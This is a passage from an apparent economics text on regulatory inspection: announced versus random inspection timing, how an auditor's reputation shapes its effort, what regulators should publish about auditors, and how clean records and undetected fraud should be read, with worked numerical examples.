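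When both aims matter, the best plan may combine the two methods. The regulator leaves a factory alone for a set period after each visit, inspects some factories when that period ends, and puts the rest into a pool from which it picks at random. If the period in the example is two years, the regulator has to inspect 33% of factories when it ends and then draw from the pool at the same rate as before. Fixed dates are more suitable when inspections are cheap, and random dates are more suitable when inspections or investment are expensive.

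Varas and colleagues cite a field experiment by Levine and others, who found that injury rates fell by 9.4% at firms that American workplace safety inspectors had picked at random, relative to firms they had not inspected. This is good evidence that the inspections improved safety, but the experiment did not include announced inspections, so we can't tell from it whether surprise made them more effective.

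The best timing differs in other models because the inspected party is rewarded differently. *Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?* (Ball and Knoepfle, 2023) considers an agent who works on a long project and is fired if caught shirking. Periodic inspections are best if work mainly brings a breakthrough closer, as it might for a laboratory developing a new heater. Random inspections are best if work mainly delays a breakdown, as it might for a factory trying to avoid a fire.

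Wagner and Knoepfle (2021), in *Relational enforcement*, find that fixed dates are also best when firms report their own lapses. The overseer in their model inspects a firm at regular intervals while it claims to comply, and suspends inspections while it admits that it does not. A regulator that relies on firms to report their lapses therefore has less need for surprise inspections than one that must detect every lapse itself.

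### Cheaper audits that lead to less delivery

Varas and colleagues assume that the regulator will carry out the inspections it announced. Ablyatifov and Lukyanov (2026), in *Reputation and Delegated Public Spending*, study a funder that decides afresh each year whether to pay an agency for a project and whether to audit it. Some agencies always deliver, while strategic ones may pocket the money. The agency knows whether its project is in the audit program, but not whether an inspector will actually come. An inspection reveals exactly what happened, and the funder drops any agency it catches.

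As an example, suppose a project costs the funder 1 and brings a benefit of 2 if the agency delivers it. The audit program inspects half of the projects in it, and funder and agency both have a discount factor of 0.8. Of 100 agencies, 72 always deliver and 28 are strategic. In the equilibrium that Ablyatifov and Lukyanov construct, the results for two costs of the program are:

| | Program costs 0.4 | Program costs 0.2 |
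|---|---|---|
| Reputation at which the funder relaxes | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Strategic agencies that keep their funding | 18 of 28 | 8 of 28 |
| All agencies that keep their funding | 90 | 80 |
| Projects delivered per year in the long run | 81 | 76 |
| Value to the funder, per agency | 2.47 | 2.80 |

The funder stops auditing every project once the expected benefit of an audit falls to its cost. An audit secures a benefit of 2 if the agency is strategic, so when an audit costs 0.4, this happens once the chance that the agency is strategic falls to 20%. When an audit costs 0.2, the funder keeps auditing every project until that chance is 10%. For a first clean inspection to lower the chance that far, more of the strategic agencies must have cheated and lost their funding. Strategic agencies are willing to cheat more often because they are indifferent between taking the money now and earning the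 funder's trust.

An agency that passes continues to deliver the projects that the funder audits, but a strategic one keeps the money meant for the rest, which are half of its projects in this example. It delivers the audited projects because it expects to gain that money, so the funder can't learn an agency's type from later clean audits.

The lower cost therefore reduces the number of projects delivered from 81 to 76, even though the agencies still receiving money deliver 95% of their projects instead of 90%. The funder is better off because it spends less on audits and wastes less on strategic agencies, so judging the reform only by the number of finished projects would make it look like a failure when it isn't.

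The outcome also depends on how the audits improve. If the program still costs 0.4 but inspects 62.5% of projects instead of half, the same 90 agencies keep their funding and deliver about 83 projects. The funder can then keep strategic agencies honest with fewer unaudited projects.

The result applies to agencies that the funder would have audited at either cost. Cheaper audits also let the funder support some agencies it would previously have rejected, and these may deliver more. Ablyatifov and Lukyanov show that the equilibrium holds only if inspections never accuse an honest agency and the agency knows whether its project is in the program, so a funder with error-prone auditors should not expect these numbers to apply.

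Ablyatifov and Lukyanov compare their result with one by Achim and Knoepfle (2025), in whose model an agent's effort maintains quality over time, as the factory's does here. In that model, cheaper oversight leads to more frequent inspections, which shorten the periods of trust that made effort worthwhile. This is closer to the over-certification trap, whereas in Ablyatifov and Lukyanov's model fewer agencies keep their funding, but those that do have as much reason to deliver as before.

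### Choosing the interval

One formula gives the longest workable interval between announced inspections for all the versions of the heater example that count the years. Let D be the difference in a firm's value between passing the next inspection and failing it, after any fee. The firm invests from the day of one inspection to the next only if the interval is no longer than

ln(λD/k)/(r + λ).

| What happens after a failure | D | Longest interval |
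|---|---|---|
| The scheme excludes the factory for good | 6.7 | 6.0 years |
| The regulator pays for inspections and publishes the result | 5.0 | 4.6 years |
| The factory pays, and can return when it improves | 4.0 | 3.4 years |

A designer can begin by estimating how much certified firms would lose by failing, what proper upkeep costs them and how quickly neglect shows. Price differences between certified and uncertified products help estimate the loss, and records of staff turnover and equipment wear help estimate how quickly neglect shows. If upkeep cost half as much in the second case, the interval could be 8.0 years. If shocks came every two years instead of every ten, the interval would have to be 2.4 years.

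The best term is usually close to the longest one that works, because shorter terms only add fees. The estimates will be rough, so it is sensible to start with a somewhat shorter term and lengthen it if firms stay careful. If λD is less than k, no interval is short enough, and more inspections won't help until the scheme makes failure more costly or upkeep cheaper.

Firms that renew well before their certificates expire may be in a trap, especially if they respond to a lower fee by renewing more often instead of saving money. Another warning sign is if certified firms earn no more than uncertified ones after paying for certification. A high pass rate at renewal is harder to interpret. It may mean that inspections are unnecessary, or that firms take care because they expect to be inspected.

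When a term is too long, firms spend little on training and maintenance just after renewal and much more just before the next inspection. An overseer can check for this by retesting a random sample of firms without notice and comparing the results by the age of the certificate. In the ten-year example, 48% of factories have high quality after a little over seven years and 61% when the certificate expires. If firms do best just before an announced visit and much worse soon after it, they may be improving temporarily to pass the inspection. Unannounced visits are then a better remedy than a shorter term with announced dates, which would give firms more chances to do this.

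## How a monitor's reputation changes the conduct it watches, and what a regulator should publish about it

The inspection schedules in the last section affect conduct through the timing of the next visit, but conduct also depends on who inspects. A manager tempted to inflate a company's profits will inflate them less if the company's auditor has a reputation for catching this. The auditor then has less to catch, and so less reason to look.

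Marinovic and Szydlowski (2023), in *Monitor Reputation and Transparency*, study this loop and what a regulator should tell the public about the monitor. They find that a monitor is most motivated by its reputation when that reputation is neither very good nor very bad, and that a regulator can do harm by publishing conclusive evidence about the monitor. The parameter values below come from the paper's 2018 draft, and the other figures follow from that draft's equations.

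### How much the manager manipulates

Suppose the heater factory belongs to a company with outside shareholders. The company is the client firm, its manager may inflate the accounts, and its auditor is the monitor. A good monitor always detects manipulation. A strategic monitor detects it with a probability a that depends on its effort, and this effort costs it ca per period. The monitor stays for the long run, but each manager stays only briefly.

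Let x be the monitor's reputation, meaning the probability that it is good, and let â be the detection probability that people expect from a strategic monitor. The manager escapes detection only if the monitor is strategic and misses the manipulation, which happens with probability (1 − x)(1 − â). Manipulation of size m, between 0 and 1, gains the manager m if it escapes detection and costs m²/2 either way. The manager therefore maximizes (1 − x)(1 − â)m − m²/2, which gives

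m = (1 − x)(1 − â).

A better reputation and greater expected effort both reduce manipulation.

Undetected manipulation may come to light later and damage the company, for example through a restatement of its accounts. These losses arrive at random, on average λm times per period, and each costs the company α/λ. Without a monitor, the manager would choose m = 1 and the company would lose α per period on average. With one, the company expects to lose only αm², because there is less manipulation and some of it gets caught. The monitor has no competitors, so it can charge the whole difference:

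fee = α(1 − m²).

A loss is a conclusive bad-news signal. A good monitor would have prevented it, so the monitor's reputation falls to zero and stays there. While no loss occurs, reputation rises at the rate

dx/dt = λxm².

The draft sets λ = 1, α = 1.75 and the discount rate r = 0.5 per period, which would be 10% a year if a period lasted five years. If everyone expects a monitor with a reputation of 0.5 to make no effort, manipulation is 0.5, the fee is 1.75 × 0.75 = 1.31, and reputation rises at a rate of 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125 per period.

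That last figure can be checked with 100 such monitors, 50 good and 50 strategic. In a tenth of a period, about 2.5 of the strategic ones suffer a loss. Good monitors then make up 50 of the 97.5 without a loss, or 51.3%, so reputation has risen by roughly a tenth of 0.125.

### Why the monitor works only in the middle

Let V be the present value of a strategic monitor's future profit. A loss destroys all of it, and detecting manipulation of size m prevents losses that would otherwise arrive at rate λm. Effort therefore pays only if

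λmV ≥ c.

Managers manipulate a great deal when the monitor has a poor reputation, but the monitor then earns so little that exposure would hardly hurt it. A monitor with an excellent reputation has a lot to lose, but it can neglect its work with little risk because managers barely manipulate. The product of m and V is greatest at an intermediate reputation.

If full effort costs c = 0.85, a strategic monitor always shirks (makes no effort), because the benefit of effort is at most about 0.84 at any reputation. At a reputation of 0.5, for example, V is 1.66 and the benefit is 0.83.

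If c is 0.75, the monitor works when its reputation is between about 0.18 and 0.63, and shirks outside that range:

| Reputation | Manipulation | Chance that a strategic monitor detects it | Fee | Value of its future profit | Benefit of effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0% | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| 0.3 | 0.57 | 19% | 1.18 | 1.32 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 13% | 1.42 | 1.72 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0% | 1.68 | 2.56 | 0.51 |

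Even in the working range, a strategic monitor never detects more than about 19% of manipulation. It can never be certain to detect everything, because a manager who expected that would not manipulate, and the monitor would then have no reason to make the effort. In equilibrium, managers manipulate just enough to make the benefit of the monitor's effort equal to its cost (λmV = c), which leaves the monitor indifferent about how hard it works. The monitor works just hard enough to make that amount of manipulation the manager's best choice.

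If effort costs less than about 0.66, the monitor no longer shirks when its reputation is low. Even with a reputation just above zero, it can keep earning fees as long as it avoids a loss, which makes its future valuable. The monitor still shirks when its reputation is very high.

In Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn's model of breakdowns, a firm with an excellent reputation keeps investing because it has the most to lose. A monitor with an excellent reputation doesn't keep investing here because managers respond to its reputation. It would if managers manipulated equally under every monitor.

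Manipulation falls steadily as an auditor's reputation rises, even where the auditor has stopped trying to detect it, so it does not follow that investors should prefer an auditor with a middling reputation. However, a very good reputation protects the accounts only by deterring managers. A strategic auditor with a reputation of 0.8 would catch none of the manipulation that managers still attempt.

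The fee also shows how much manipulation clients expect. Rearranging the fee equation gives m = √(1 − p/α), where m is manipulation and p is the fee, so a fee of 1.31 implies manipulation of 0.5. If the auditor had to compete on price, the fee would be lower than the value of its work, and this calculation would overstate manipulation.

### Why publishing the truth can increase manipulation

An extension of the model adds a regulator who knows the monitor's type and wants to minimize manipulation, but can only publish information. If the regulator proves that a monitor is good, managers stop manipulating. If it proves that a monitor is strategic, the monitor has no reputation left to protect, so it stops working and managers manipulate fully.

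When strategic monitors always shirk, these effects cancel out. Of 100 monitors with a reputation of 0.3, the regulator would reveal 30 as good and 70 as strategic. Average manipulation would be 0.7, the same as before the announcement, so publishing changes who manipulates but not the average amount.

When c is 0.75, however, a monitor with a reputation of 0.3 already deters some manipulation, which is only 0.57. Revealing every monitor's type raises the average to 0.7. Part of the benefit of silence is temporary, because losses eventually expose some strategic monitors anyway. Averaged over time, with later periods discounted, manipulation is about 0.64 if the regulator stays silent and 0.70 if it reveals every type immediately.

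A fixed delay does not solve the problem. If the regulator will reveal the monitor's type on a known date, a strategic monitor's future profit ends then, so it has less to lose from earlier exposure as the date approaches. A strategic monitor with a reputation of 0.5 or higher has no reason to work unless its future profit is worth at least 1.5. Even at the highest possible fee, it cannot expect that much during the last 1.1 periods before the date. If a period is five years, it makes no effort for at least the last five and a half years.

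Waiting to publish until the monitor's reputation reaches a set level has the same defect, because a strategic monitor then gains nothing by reaching that level. In the draft, Marinovic and Szydlowski prove that both kinds of delay are worse for the regulator than never publishing.

The draft finds that simply publishing good news about monitors and withholding bad news is worse than publishing nothing. If the regulator announced every good monitor at once, its silence about the others would reveal that they were bad.

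### How random timing and noise can help

Some disclosure can still be better than none if nobody knows when it will come. Suppose there are 100 monitors with a reputation of 0.1, which is too low for strategic monitors to work. Ten are good and 90 are strategic. The remaining strategic monitors will start working once their reputation reaches about 0.18, which happens only after 44 strategic monitors have been exposed.

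If the regulator stays silent, losses alone take 0.78 periods to expose that many. If the regulator also exposes strategic monitors at random, each at an average rate of once every two periods, it takes about half a period. The survivors start working sooner, and the disclosures discourage nobody in the meantime because the strategic monitors were not working anyway.

Good news is more useful near the top of the working range. At a reputation of 0.6, a monitor is close to the point where it stops working, and its reputation is rising by about 0.09 per period. Suppose the regulator confirms good monitors at random, with an average wait of five periods. Each confirmed monitor deters manipulation completely. Unconfirmed monitors look slightly worse the longer they wait, so if their effort stays the same, their reputation rises by only about 0.04 per period and they spend longer in the range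 where they work.

The drawback of both policies is that they give a strategic monitor with a good reputation less to protect, because it expects disclosure to hurt it, either by exposing it or by passing it over. Marinovic and Szydlowski show that the benefit outweighs this drawback for bad news at low reputations and for good news just below the top of the working range, as long as disclosures are rare enough. Their numerical solutions give similar results when disclosures are more frequent. They could not derive the best policy for the whole working range, but when they restricted the regulator to one cutoff for bad news and another for good news, the policy they computed had the same pattern.

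With c = 0.75, the advice is roughly as follows:

| Reputation | What a strategic monitor does | What the regulator should try to reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.18 | Shirks | Proof that the monitor is strategic |
| Just above 0.18 | Works | Possibly the same, since the cutoff for bad news can lie inside the working range |
| Just below 0.63 | Works | Proof that the monitor is good |
| Above 0.63 | Shirks | Nothing |

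The draft explains the last row as a reward for good work. Disclosure cannot make a monitor at the top work, but a monitor that expected it would have less reason to reach the top and would work less before getting there. The published version differs slightly in that the regulator is indifferent between all disclosure policies once the monitor has reached the top range (Marinovic and Szydlowski, 2022, *Online Appendix for “Monitor Reputation and Transparency”*). Withholding information at that point can therefore help only if the regulator promised beforehand to do so.

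The published version's abstract also includes the claim that noisy information can help, which is not in the draft's abstract. In an invented example, the regulator inspects each of the same 100 monitors, with a reputation of 0.1, once and publishes the results immediately. It passes all ten good monitors but misses the faults of one in three strategic monitors, so 30 of the 90 strategic monitors also pass. A monitor that passes now has a reputation of 0.25, which is high enough for it to work, and its clients' managers manipulate by 0.63. The other 60 monitors lose their reputations, and their clients' managers manipulate fully. Average manipulation is 0.85, compared with 0.90 if the regulator either publishes nothing or reveals every monitor's type.

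The inspection in this example breaks Pollrich and Wagner's rule against giving the top grade to bad products, so it helps only if everyone trusts the regulator.

### Choosing what to investigate

A regulator can hardly choose at random when to disclose that an auditor's controls are bad, but the time an investigation takes to find anything is unpredictable. Marinovic and Szydlowski therefore suggest that the regulator publish whatever it finds immediately and choose what to look for. It should look for proof that an auditor is bad when the auditor's reputation is poor, and for proof that it is sound when its reputation is fairly good.

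Existing methods are better at detecting serious problems than at confirming that a firm is sound. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects American auditors, looks for failures in their quality control. It may find a serious one, but finding none does not prove that an auditor is good. Similarly, a stress test may show that a bank would not survive a severe recession, but a bank that passes can still fail.

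When penalties for managers are stronger, the regulator should disclose more, not less. Stronger penalties lead managers to manipulate less, so the monitor is less likely to suffer for shirking and works over a narrower range of reputations. Disclosure then discourages less effort, so the regulator can look for bad news about monitors with better reputations than before. In the draft, this result comes from numerical solutions, not a proof, but the published abstract repeats it.

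The same reasoning applies when monitoring becomes more expensive. When losses cost clients more, however, the regulator should disclose less, because clients pay a higher fee and the monitor therefore has more to protect. This advice depends on the client bearing the loss. If a company's accounts mislead its lenders and the company itself loses little, greater harm to the lenders does not raise the auditor's fee, so it gives the auditor no extra reason to work.

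### The twelve-month rule for auditors

Section 104 of the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, reproduced in OpenJurist's *15 USC 7214*, bars the PCAOB from publishing its criticisms of an auditor's quality-control system if the auditor addresses them to the board's satisfaction within 12 months of the report. According to a summary by PolicyRisk, the full reports go to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and state regulators, and an auditor may ask the SEC to review some disputes, including whether the auditor has fixed a problem.

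In their draft, Marinovic and Szydlowski treat the rule as the kind of fixed delay that weakens incentives. They also note that the actual delay varies because the board and the auditor negotiate after the deadline.

The rule's delay before publication also gives an auditor time to correct its faults. The model leaves this out because it assumes a monitor cannot change its type. A real auditor can hire better reviewers or change its procedures, and the threat of publication gives it a reason to. CFO, a magazine for finance executives, quoted a speaker at a congressional hearing who called the rule "a wonderful discipline" and compared it to telling a child to pass school this year.

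The rule also affects auditors differently depending on their reputations, much like the policy the model supports. Suppose that correcting a fault costs 1 and that publication would destroy the auditor's reputation. In the table above, an auditor with a reputation of 0.5 has future profit worth 1.72, so it would pay for the correction. An auditor with a reputation of 0.1 has only 0.52 to lose, so it would let the board publish. Published criticisms would then mostly concern auditors with poor reputations, for whom bad news reduces effort least.

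The weakness is that outsiders have to trust the board's judgment. They don't know which auditors the board criticized and later cleared, so they cannot tell whether it accepts superficial changes. CFO reported that the same speaker had heard public concern about keeping key parts of the inspections confidential.

The board has more freedom over the rest of its reports. In the PCAOB speech *Seeing Through the Regulatory Looking Glass*, a board official explained that early reports included only limited categories of audit deficiencies and did not name the companies whose audits were deficient. Those were mostly the board's own choices. The board later added more types of deficiency to its reports on the six largest audit firms.

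These choices matter because the board seldom relies on direct punishment. According to the draft, it investigated 198 firms in 2016 and took 54 disciplinary actions. Auditors can also lose clients because of published reports, so publication is itself a penalty.

### Stress tests as reports on monitors

A bank is also a monitor, because it checks borrowers before lending to them and may then sell the loans to investors. Its type is the quality of its internal controls, a default is the bad news, and the price it gets for its loans corresponds to the fee. Stress tests, in which regulators estimate how a bank would fare in a recession, can reveal how well the bank has chosen its borrowers. For one round of tests, the Federal Reserve collected data on more than 350 million retail loans from 18 firms.

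According to the 2018 draft, rules under the Dodd–Frank Act required banks to run their own tests, submit the results by July 31 and publish them between October 15 and 31. Marinovic and Szydlowski cite this as another example of a fixed schedule. Their argument would apply in full if the results proved whether a bank's controls were good. But a bank's loans can look weak because a local industry has collapsed, or strong because of a boom, so the results are closer to the noisy information that the published version describes as potentially helpful. The harm from a fixed publication date therefore depends on how conclusive the results are.

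Regulators also have to decide whether to publish the models they use to assess banks. Zhao (2023) studies this choice when banks have some discretion over what they report. Publishing the models helps banks understand how their assets would perform under different economic conditions, but it also encourages banks with socially undesirable assets to manipulate their reports to get a favorable assessment. Marinovic and Szydlowski's model does not include such manipulation of the regulator's test, because their regulator learns the monitor's type directly.

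### The case for publishing everything

The strongest argument for transparency is that clients could use the information to change monitors. Marinovic and Szydlowski assume that the client has only one monitor available, and they note that destroying an auditor's reputation is especially harmful when no replacement is available in the short run. In the example with 100 monitors at a reputation of 0.3, average manipulation was 0.70 under full disclosure and 0.64 under silence. If each monitor started with one client, and ten of the 70 clients with strategic monitors could move to good ones, average manipulation under full disclosure would fall to 0.60, which is lower than under silence.

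The benefit of silence can also be small. At a reputation of 0.5, it reduces the discounted average of manipulation only from 0.50 to about 0.48. Investors also use information about auditors for other purposes, such as deciding which companies' accounts to examine more closely, and these could easily matter more than that small reduction. When effort is so burdensome that monitors never work, publishing doesn't increase manipulation.

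Publicity may also make the regulator work harder. Guo and Tian (2024), in *Regulatory Transparency and Regulators' Effort*, studied what happened when the SEC began to publish its reviews of companies' filings. Their results suggest that disclosure increased the regulators' effort and improved their performance, although critics had warned that it could make officials less willing to question possible wrongdoing. The study concerns the regulator's own work, so it does not test whether exposing an auditor weakens the auditor's incentives. But it is a reason to be wary of a regulator that asks for secrecy, because secrecy about auditors also conceals how well the regulator inspects them.

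American rules now require audit firms to name the partner in charge of each audit. Basu and Shekhar (2022), in *What's in a Name?*, argue that this gives partners more reason to protect their own reputations, which can improve audits, but less reason to check each other's work, because a colleague's failure now does less harm to the other partners' reputations. Audit quality may therefore fall, though Basu and Shekhar propose several remedies.

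A regulator can weigh these arguments by asking what clients would do with the information. The case for publishing quickly is strong if several good auditors have room for new clients. But if only one or two auditors are large enough to handle a company's accounts, publishing one auditor's failings may leave the company with the same auditor, who then has less reason to do careful work.

### What the argument for secrecy assumes

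The regulator has to be able to keep its promise about what it will publish, even when it later wants to break it. If it learns that a monitor with a reputation of 0.5 is good, it could reduce manipulation from 0.44 to zero by announcing this. If it learns that the monitor is strategic, an announcement would raise manipulation to 1. The regulator is therefore tempted to announce good monitors immediately and stay silent about strategic ones. Managers would foresee this and treat silence as proof that a monitor was strategic, so the regulator would end up revealing everything.

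Writing the twelve-month rule into a statute can make the promise credible. An agency that decides case by case will find it harder to convince anyone that its silence means nothing.

The model also assumes that every loss is conclusive evidence against the monitor. If good auditors sometimes missed manipulation, a loss would not destroy a reputation, and the monitor would have less reason to prevent one. At a reputation of 0.5, the benefit of effort when the monitor always shirks is 0.83. If a loss cut the monitor's future profit by only half, the benefit would be about 0.41, so effort would have to cost much less for the monitor to work. A regulator should therefore find out how many clients auditors lose after a failure before deciding that staying silent will preserve their effort.

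The assumption that an auditor's type is fixed matters because it makes exposure permanent. If an auditor could replace its leaders and regain trust, a loss would hurt it less, and it would still have some reason to work after being exposed. Marinovic and Szydlowski expect that letting types change would weaken the effect of a loss but leave the general pattern the same. However, they did not solve that version of the model, and the twelve-month rule is attractive because an auditor might improve.

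The managers in the model respond only to current incentives. This assumption is reasonable for a manager who expects to leave soon. But a manager who will face the same monitor for years may misbehave partly to discourage the monitor from maintaining its ability to detect misconduct, as Marinovic and Szydlowski show in *Monitoring with career concerns*.

*Peer Learning, Enforcement, and Reputation*, by Chen, Du and colleagues, studies a regulator that wants firms to think it strict, while the firms test it through their misconduct. If the regulator cares a great deal about its reputation, letting firms see how it treated other firms encourages misconduct overall. Otherwise, it deters misconduct. Publishing enforcement decisions therefore changes the regulator's incentives as well as those of the firms it oversees.

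## Interpreting a long record without findings

A factory may go years without a finding because it is well run, because its inspector is bad at finding faults, or because the inspector never visits.

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 heater factories always cut corners. Half of these offenders and half of the other factories have a good inspector, and the rest have a bad one. Good inspectors catch 60% of their remaining offenders each year, and bad inspectors never catch anybody. After one year, 940 factories have clean records, and 140 of them (15%) cut corners. After five years, 901 have clean records, and 101 of them (11%) cut corners. All but one of those 101 have a bad inspector, so further clean years would not bring the share below 11%.

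Real fraud may be about as hard to rule out. Marinovic and Szydlowski cite estimates by Dyck and colleagues that fraud is detected at 4% of companies in a given year and that monitors miss about 70% of fraud. If both figures are right, roughly one in ten companies without a finding that year is committing fraud.

These calculations treat conduct as fixed. But managers can see the same record, and a manager who has escaped detection for years has learned something about how well the monitor detects misconduct.

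### A discovery that exposes an earlier miss

A monitor may have found something and kept quiet about it. *The Auditor's Slippery Slope* (2010), by Corona and Randhawa, models an auditor and a manager over two periods. As Marinovic and Szydlowski describe it, nobody knows at first how good the auditor is at detecting fraud or how inclined the manager is to commit it. The manager may try a fraud in the first period and go further in the second if the auditor misses it. If the manager has a good reputation, a dishonest auditor who discovers the second fraud may say nothing, because reporting it would reveal the earlier miss.

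In an invented example, 70% of auditors are able and catch 90% of frauds, while the rest are weak and catch 40%. A dishonest manager falsifies the accounts two years in a row, and the auditor notices only in the second year. If the auditor reports it, investors learn that the auditor missed one fraud and caught one. A weak auditor misses the first fraud and catches the second 24% of the time (0.6 × 0.4), and an able one only 9% (0.1 × 0.9), so investors' belief that the auditor is able drops from 70% to 47%.

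Suppose the auditor stays silent instead and investors think there is a 5% chance that the manager is dishonest. Their belief that the auditor is able then barely moves, to 69%, even if they expect auditors to hide such discoveries. Reporting is better for the auditor's reputation only if investors already think the manager is more than 83% likely to be dishonest. The auditor therefore has the most reason to hide fraud at companies that investors trust.

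A record that stays clean after a change of auditor is better evidence of good conduct than an equally long record from a single auditor, because the new auditor has no missed violations of its own to hide.

### Manipulation as a test of the monitor

In Marinovic and Szydlowski's *Monitoring with Career Concerns*, neither the manager nor the monitor knows whether the monitor is good. A manager who manipulates without being caught becomes more confident that the monitor is bad, so manipulation is partly a way to test the monitor.

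The 2020 draft assumes that each side can see what the other is doing. The monitor can tell that something unusual is going on but may lack the expertise to prove a violation. The draft's example is Enron, whose directors knew about and authorized high-risk accounting practices, according to a US Senate investigation.

Let p be the probability that the monitor is good, m the amount of manipulation, and e the monitor's effort to keep its skills up to date, where m and e are between 0 and 1. Until the monitor finds something, p changes at the rate

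dp/dt = −λp(1 − p)m − γp(1 − e),

where λ is the rate at which a good monitor detects full manipulation and γ is the rate at which a good monitor that makes no effort loses its ability for good. The first term is what both sides learn when manipulation goes undetected, and the second is the decay of the monitor's skill.

Because the only possible news in this model is good, a period without news can only lower the monitor's reputation or leave it unchanged. Such a period raised the monitor's reputation in the previous section's model, where the only possible news was bad.

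Suppose a factory manager gains 1 a year from falsifying safety records. A good monitor takes two years on average to find proof (λ = 0.5), and a bad one never finds any. If the monitor finds proof, the manager loses 5 and the relationship ends. Both sides discount the future at 10% a year.

A manager who thought only about the present would manipulate if p were below 0.4, because at 0.4 the expected penalty of 0.5 × 0.4 × 5 = 1 a year equals the gain. A manager who looks ahead, and faces a monitor that always keeps its skills up, will manipulate at any p below 0.8. At p = 0.8, a 0.2 chance that the monitor is bad, which would let the manager manipulate forever and gain 10, exactly balances a 0.8 chance that the monitor is good, which would mean an expected loss of 2.5. The manager accepts an expected penalty of 2 a year for a gain of 1 because manipulating may reveal whether the monitor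 is good.

The draft's most surprising result is that a monitor's investment in its skills encourages manipulation. If the monitor never trained and γ were 0.2, the manager would manipulate only when p was below 0.36. Above that level, the manager would do better to behave well for a while and let the monitor's skills decay. At p = 0.8, manipulating immediately is worth 2.5 to the manager, but waiting four years first is worth 4.4. If the monitor trains, the manager gains nothing by waiting.

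In equilibrium, the monitor decides whether to train. Suppose training costs it 0.1 a year and a finding is worth 5 to it. As in the previous section, it works only when its reputation is in a middle range. It neglects its skills while the manager behaves well, because there is nothing to find. It trains once manipulation starts and gives up when p falls to 0.16. There are many equilibria, in which manipulation starts at different values of p between 0.36 and 0.81. For a monitor that begins with p = 0.9, the two extremes are:

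| | Manipulation starts late | Manipulation starts early |
|---|---|---|
| Value of p when it starts | 0.36 | 0.81 |
| Time before it starts | 4.6 years | 0.6 years |
| Time before the monitor gives up | 6.8 years | 6.7 years |
| Managers eventually caught | 32% | 79% |
| Expected years of manipulation, discounted | 4.6 | 3.2 |

After four years without a finding, p is about 0.4 both in the equilibrium where the manager has done nothing wrong yet and in the one where the manager has been falsifying records for more than three years.

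Judged by the last row of the table, the late-starting equilibrium is the worse of the two, because the monitor has usually lost the ability to stop manipulation by the time the manager starts. The draft calls this equilibrium the best because the manager manipulates over a smaller range of beliefs. Its conclusion that a "light touch" is better is therefore a weak argument against training inspectors.

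The result also changes if undetected manipulation can come to light by itself. Managers then still manipulate to learn about the monitor, but the monitor's effort no longer encourages them. And if the monitor's pay rises steeply enough with its reputation, it may keep its skills up even while managers behave well.

### Why term limits help

A manager who discovers that the monitor is bad benefits only while that monitor stays. Suppose the monitor in the example always keeps its skills up but leaves after a fixed term, and the manager expects to gain nothing under its successor. With no term limit, the manager starts manipulating if p is below 0.80. This threshold falls to 0.72 with ten years left in the term, 0.62 with five, and 0.51 with two.

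Marinovic and Szydlowski find that a term limit also makes the monitor work harder if losing the position would hurt it. They contrast these reasons with the usual argument for term limits, that people who stay too long let their skills go out of date. According to the draft, board members must step down after 9 years in the United Kingdom and 12 in France. The next section covers whether rotation improves audits in practice.

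Long service can also lead to bribery. In an extension of the model, the manager can pay the monitor to ignore evidence. In the example above, an exposed manager loses 5 as a penalty and up to 10 in future gains. The monitor refuses every bribe only if a finding is worth more than 15 to it. If a finding is worth between 14 and 15, the monitor refuses bribes while its reputation is good and starts taking them once years without findings have damaged it. If a finding is worth less than 14, as with the value of 5 assumed earlier, the monitor takes bribes from the start.

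### Why undetected fraud grows

In the example, the manager chooses only whether to manipulate. Cheynel, Cianciaruso and Zhou (2024), in *Fraud Power Laws*, also let learning affect the size of the fraud. Using data on misstated accounts, they find that extremely large frauds make up an unexpectedly high share of those detected. In their model, a manager who keeps escaping detection becomes less confident in the monitor's ability to detect fraud, so the fraud grows steeply.

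An invented example shows how this can produce very large frauds. Suppose 1,000 managers start committing fraud. 500 of them have a good monitor, who catches half of the remaining frauds each year, and the other 500 have a monitor who catches none. Managers do not know which kind they have, and they double the size of their fraud whenever the chance of detection halves.

| Year | Chance that the monitor is good | Size of each fraud | Frauds detected |
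|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1.0 | 250 |
| 2 | 33% | 1.5 | 125 |
| 3 | 20% | 2.5 | 63 |
| 4 | 11% | 4.5 | 31 |
| 5 | 6% | 8.5 | 16 |

After the first few years, frauds nearly double in size each year while the number detected halves. This is close to a power law, in which the number of cases falls by the same proportion every time the size doubles. The 16 frauds detected in year five involve about half as much money as the 250 detected in year one. The 500 managers with bad monitors never appear in the data, and their frauds keep growing.

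The pattern in the data fits this explanation but does not prove it, because companies differ widely in size and large ones can commit large frauds from the start. A better test is to trace individual frauds back to their first year and see whether they grew.

A finding late in a record can be more alarming than an early one. If an inspector finds a large violation after a long period without findings, the first step should be to find out when the violation began.

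### Deterrence that outlasts enforcement

A finding can also keep later records clean, even if the monitor has stopped looking. *Residual Deterrence* (Dilme and Garrett, 2019) starts from evidence that offending falls for a time after the authorities publicize a success. The paper explains this fall with a model in which starting enforcement is expensive, because the authorities must hire specialists, research their targets and coordinate staff.

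Suppose a regulator sets up a team to look for unsafe heaters and announces its first conviction. Everyone now knows the team is active. In each quarter there is a 20% chance that the regulator quietly disbands it, so the chance that it still exists falls to 41% after four quarters and 33% after five. If factories comply only when that chance is above 40%, they comply for a year and then start to break the rules again.

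Nobody violates during that year, so there are no findings whether the team exists or not, and factories can't infer from the lack of findings whether it does. They become bolder only because time has passed. The regulator can save money by disbanding the team while its effect lasts, and once violations are common enough, it is worth paying for a team again. Marinovic and Szydlowski describe the result as cycles of enforcement.

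A clean record in the months after a well-known conviction is good evidence about conduct but poor evidence that anyone is still enforcing the rules. It helps to know the date of the last conviction anywhere in the industry, because one factory's file may not mention it.

### The capacity trap

In the cases so far, silence means that a monitor found nothing or reported nothing. It may also mean that no one inspected. Lukyanov (2026), in *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap*, distinguishes an audit that finds nothing from the absence of an audit by assuming that the firm and the inspector both see whether an audit happens and what it finds.

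A working inspector can choose how hard to try, and more effort makes an audit more likely but not certain. A constrained inspector, who may lack staff or access, audits at a low fixed rate. The firm either always complies or is strategic, complying only when it serves its interests. An audit can miss a violation, but if it finds one, the relationship ends.

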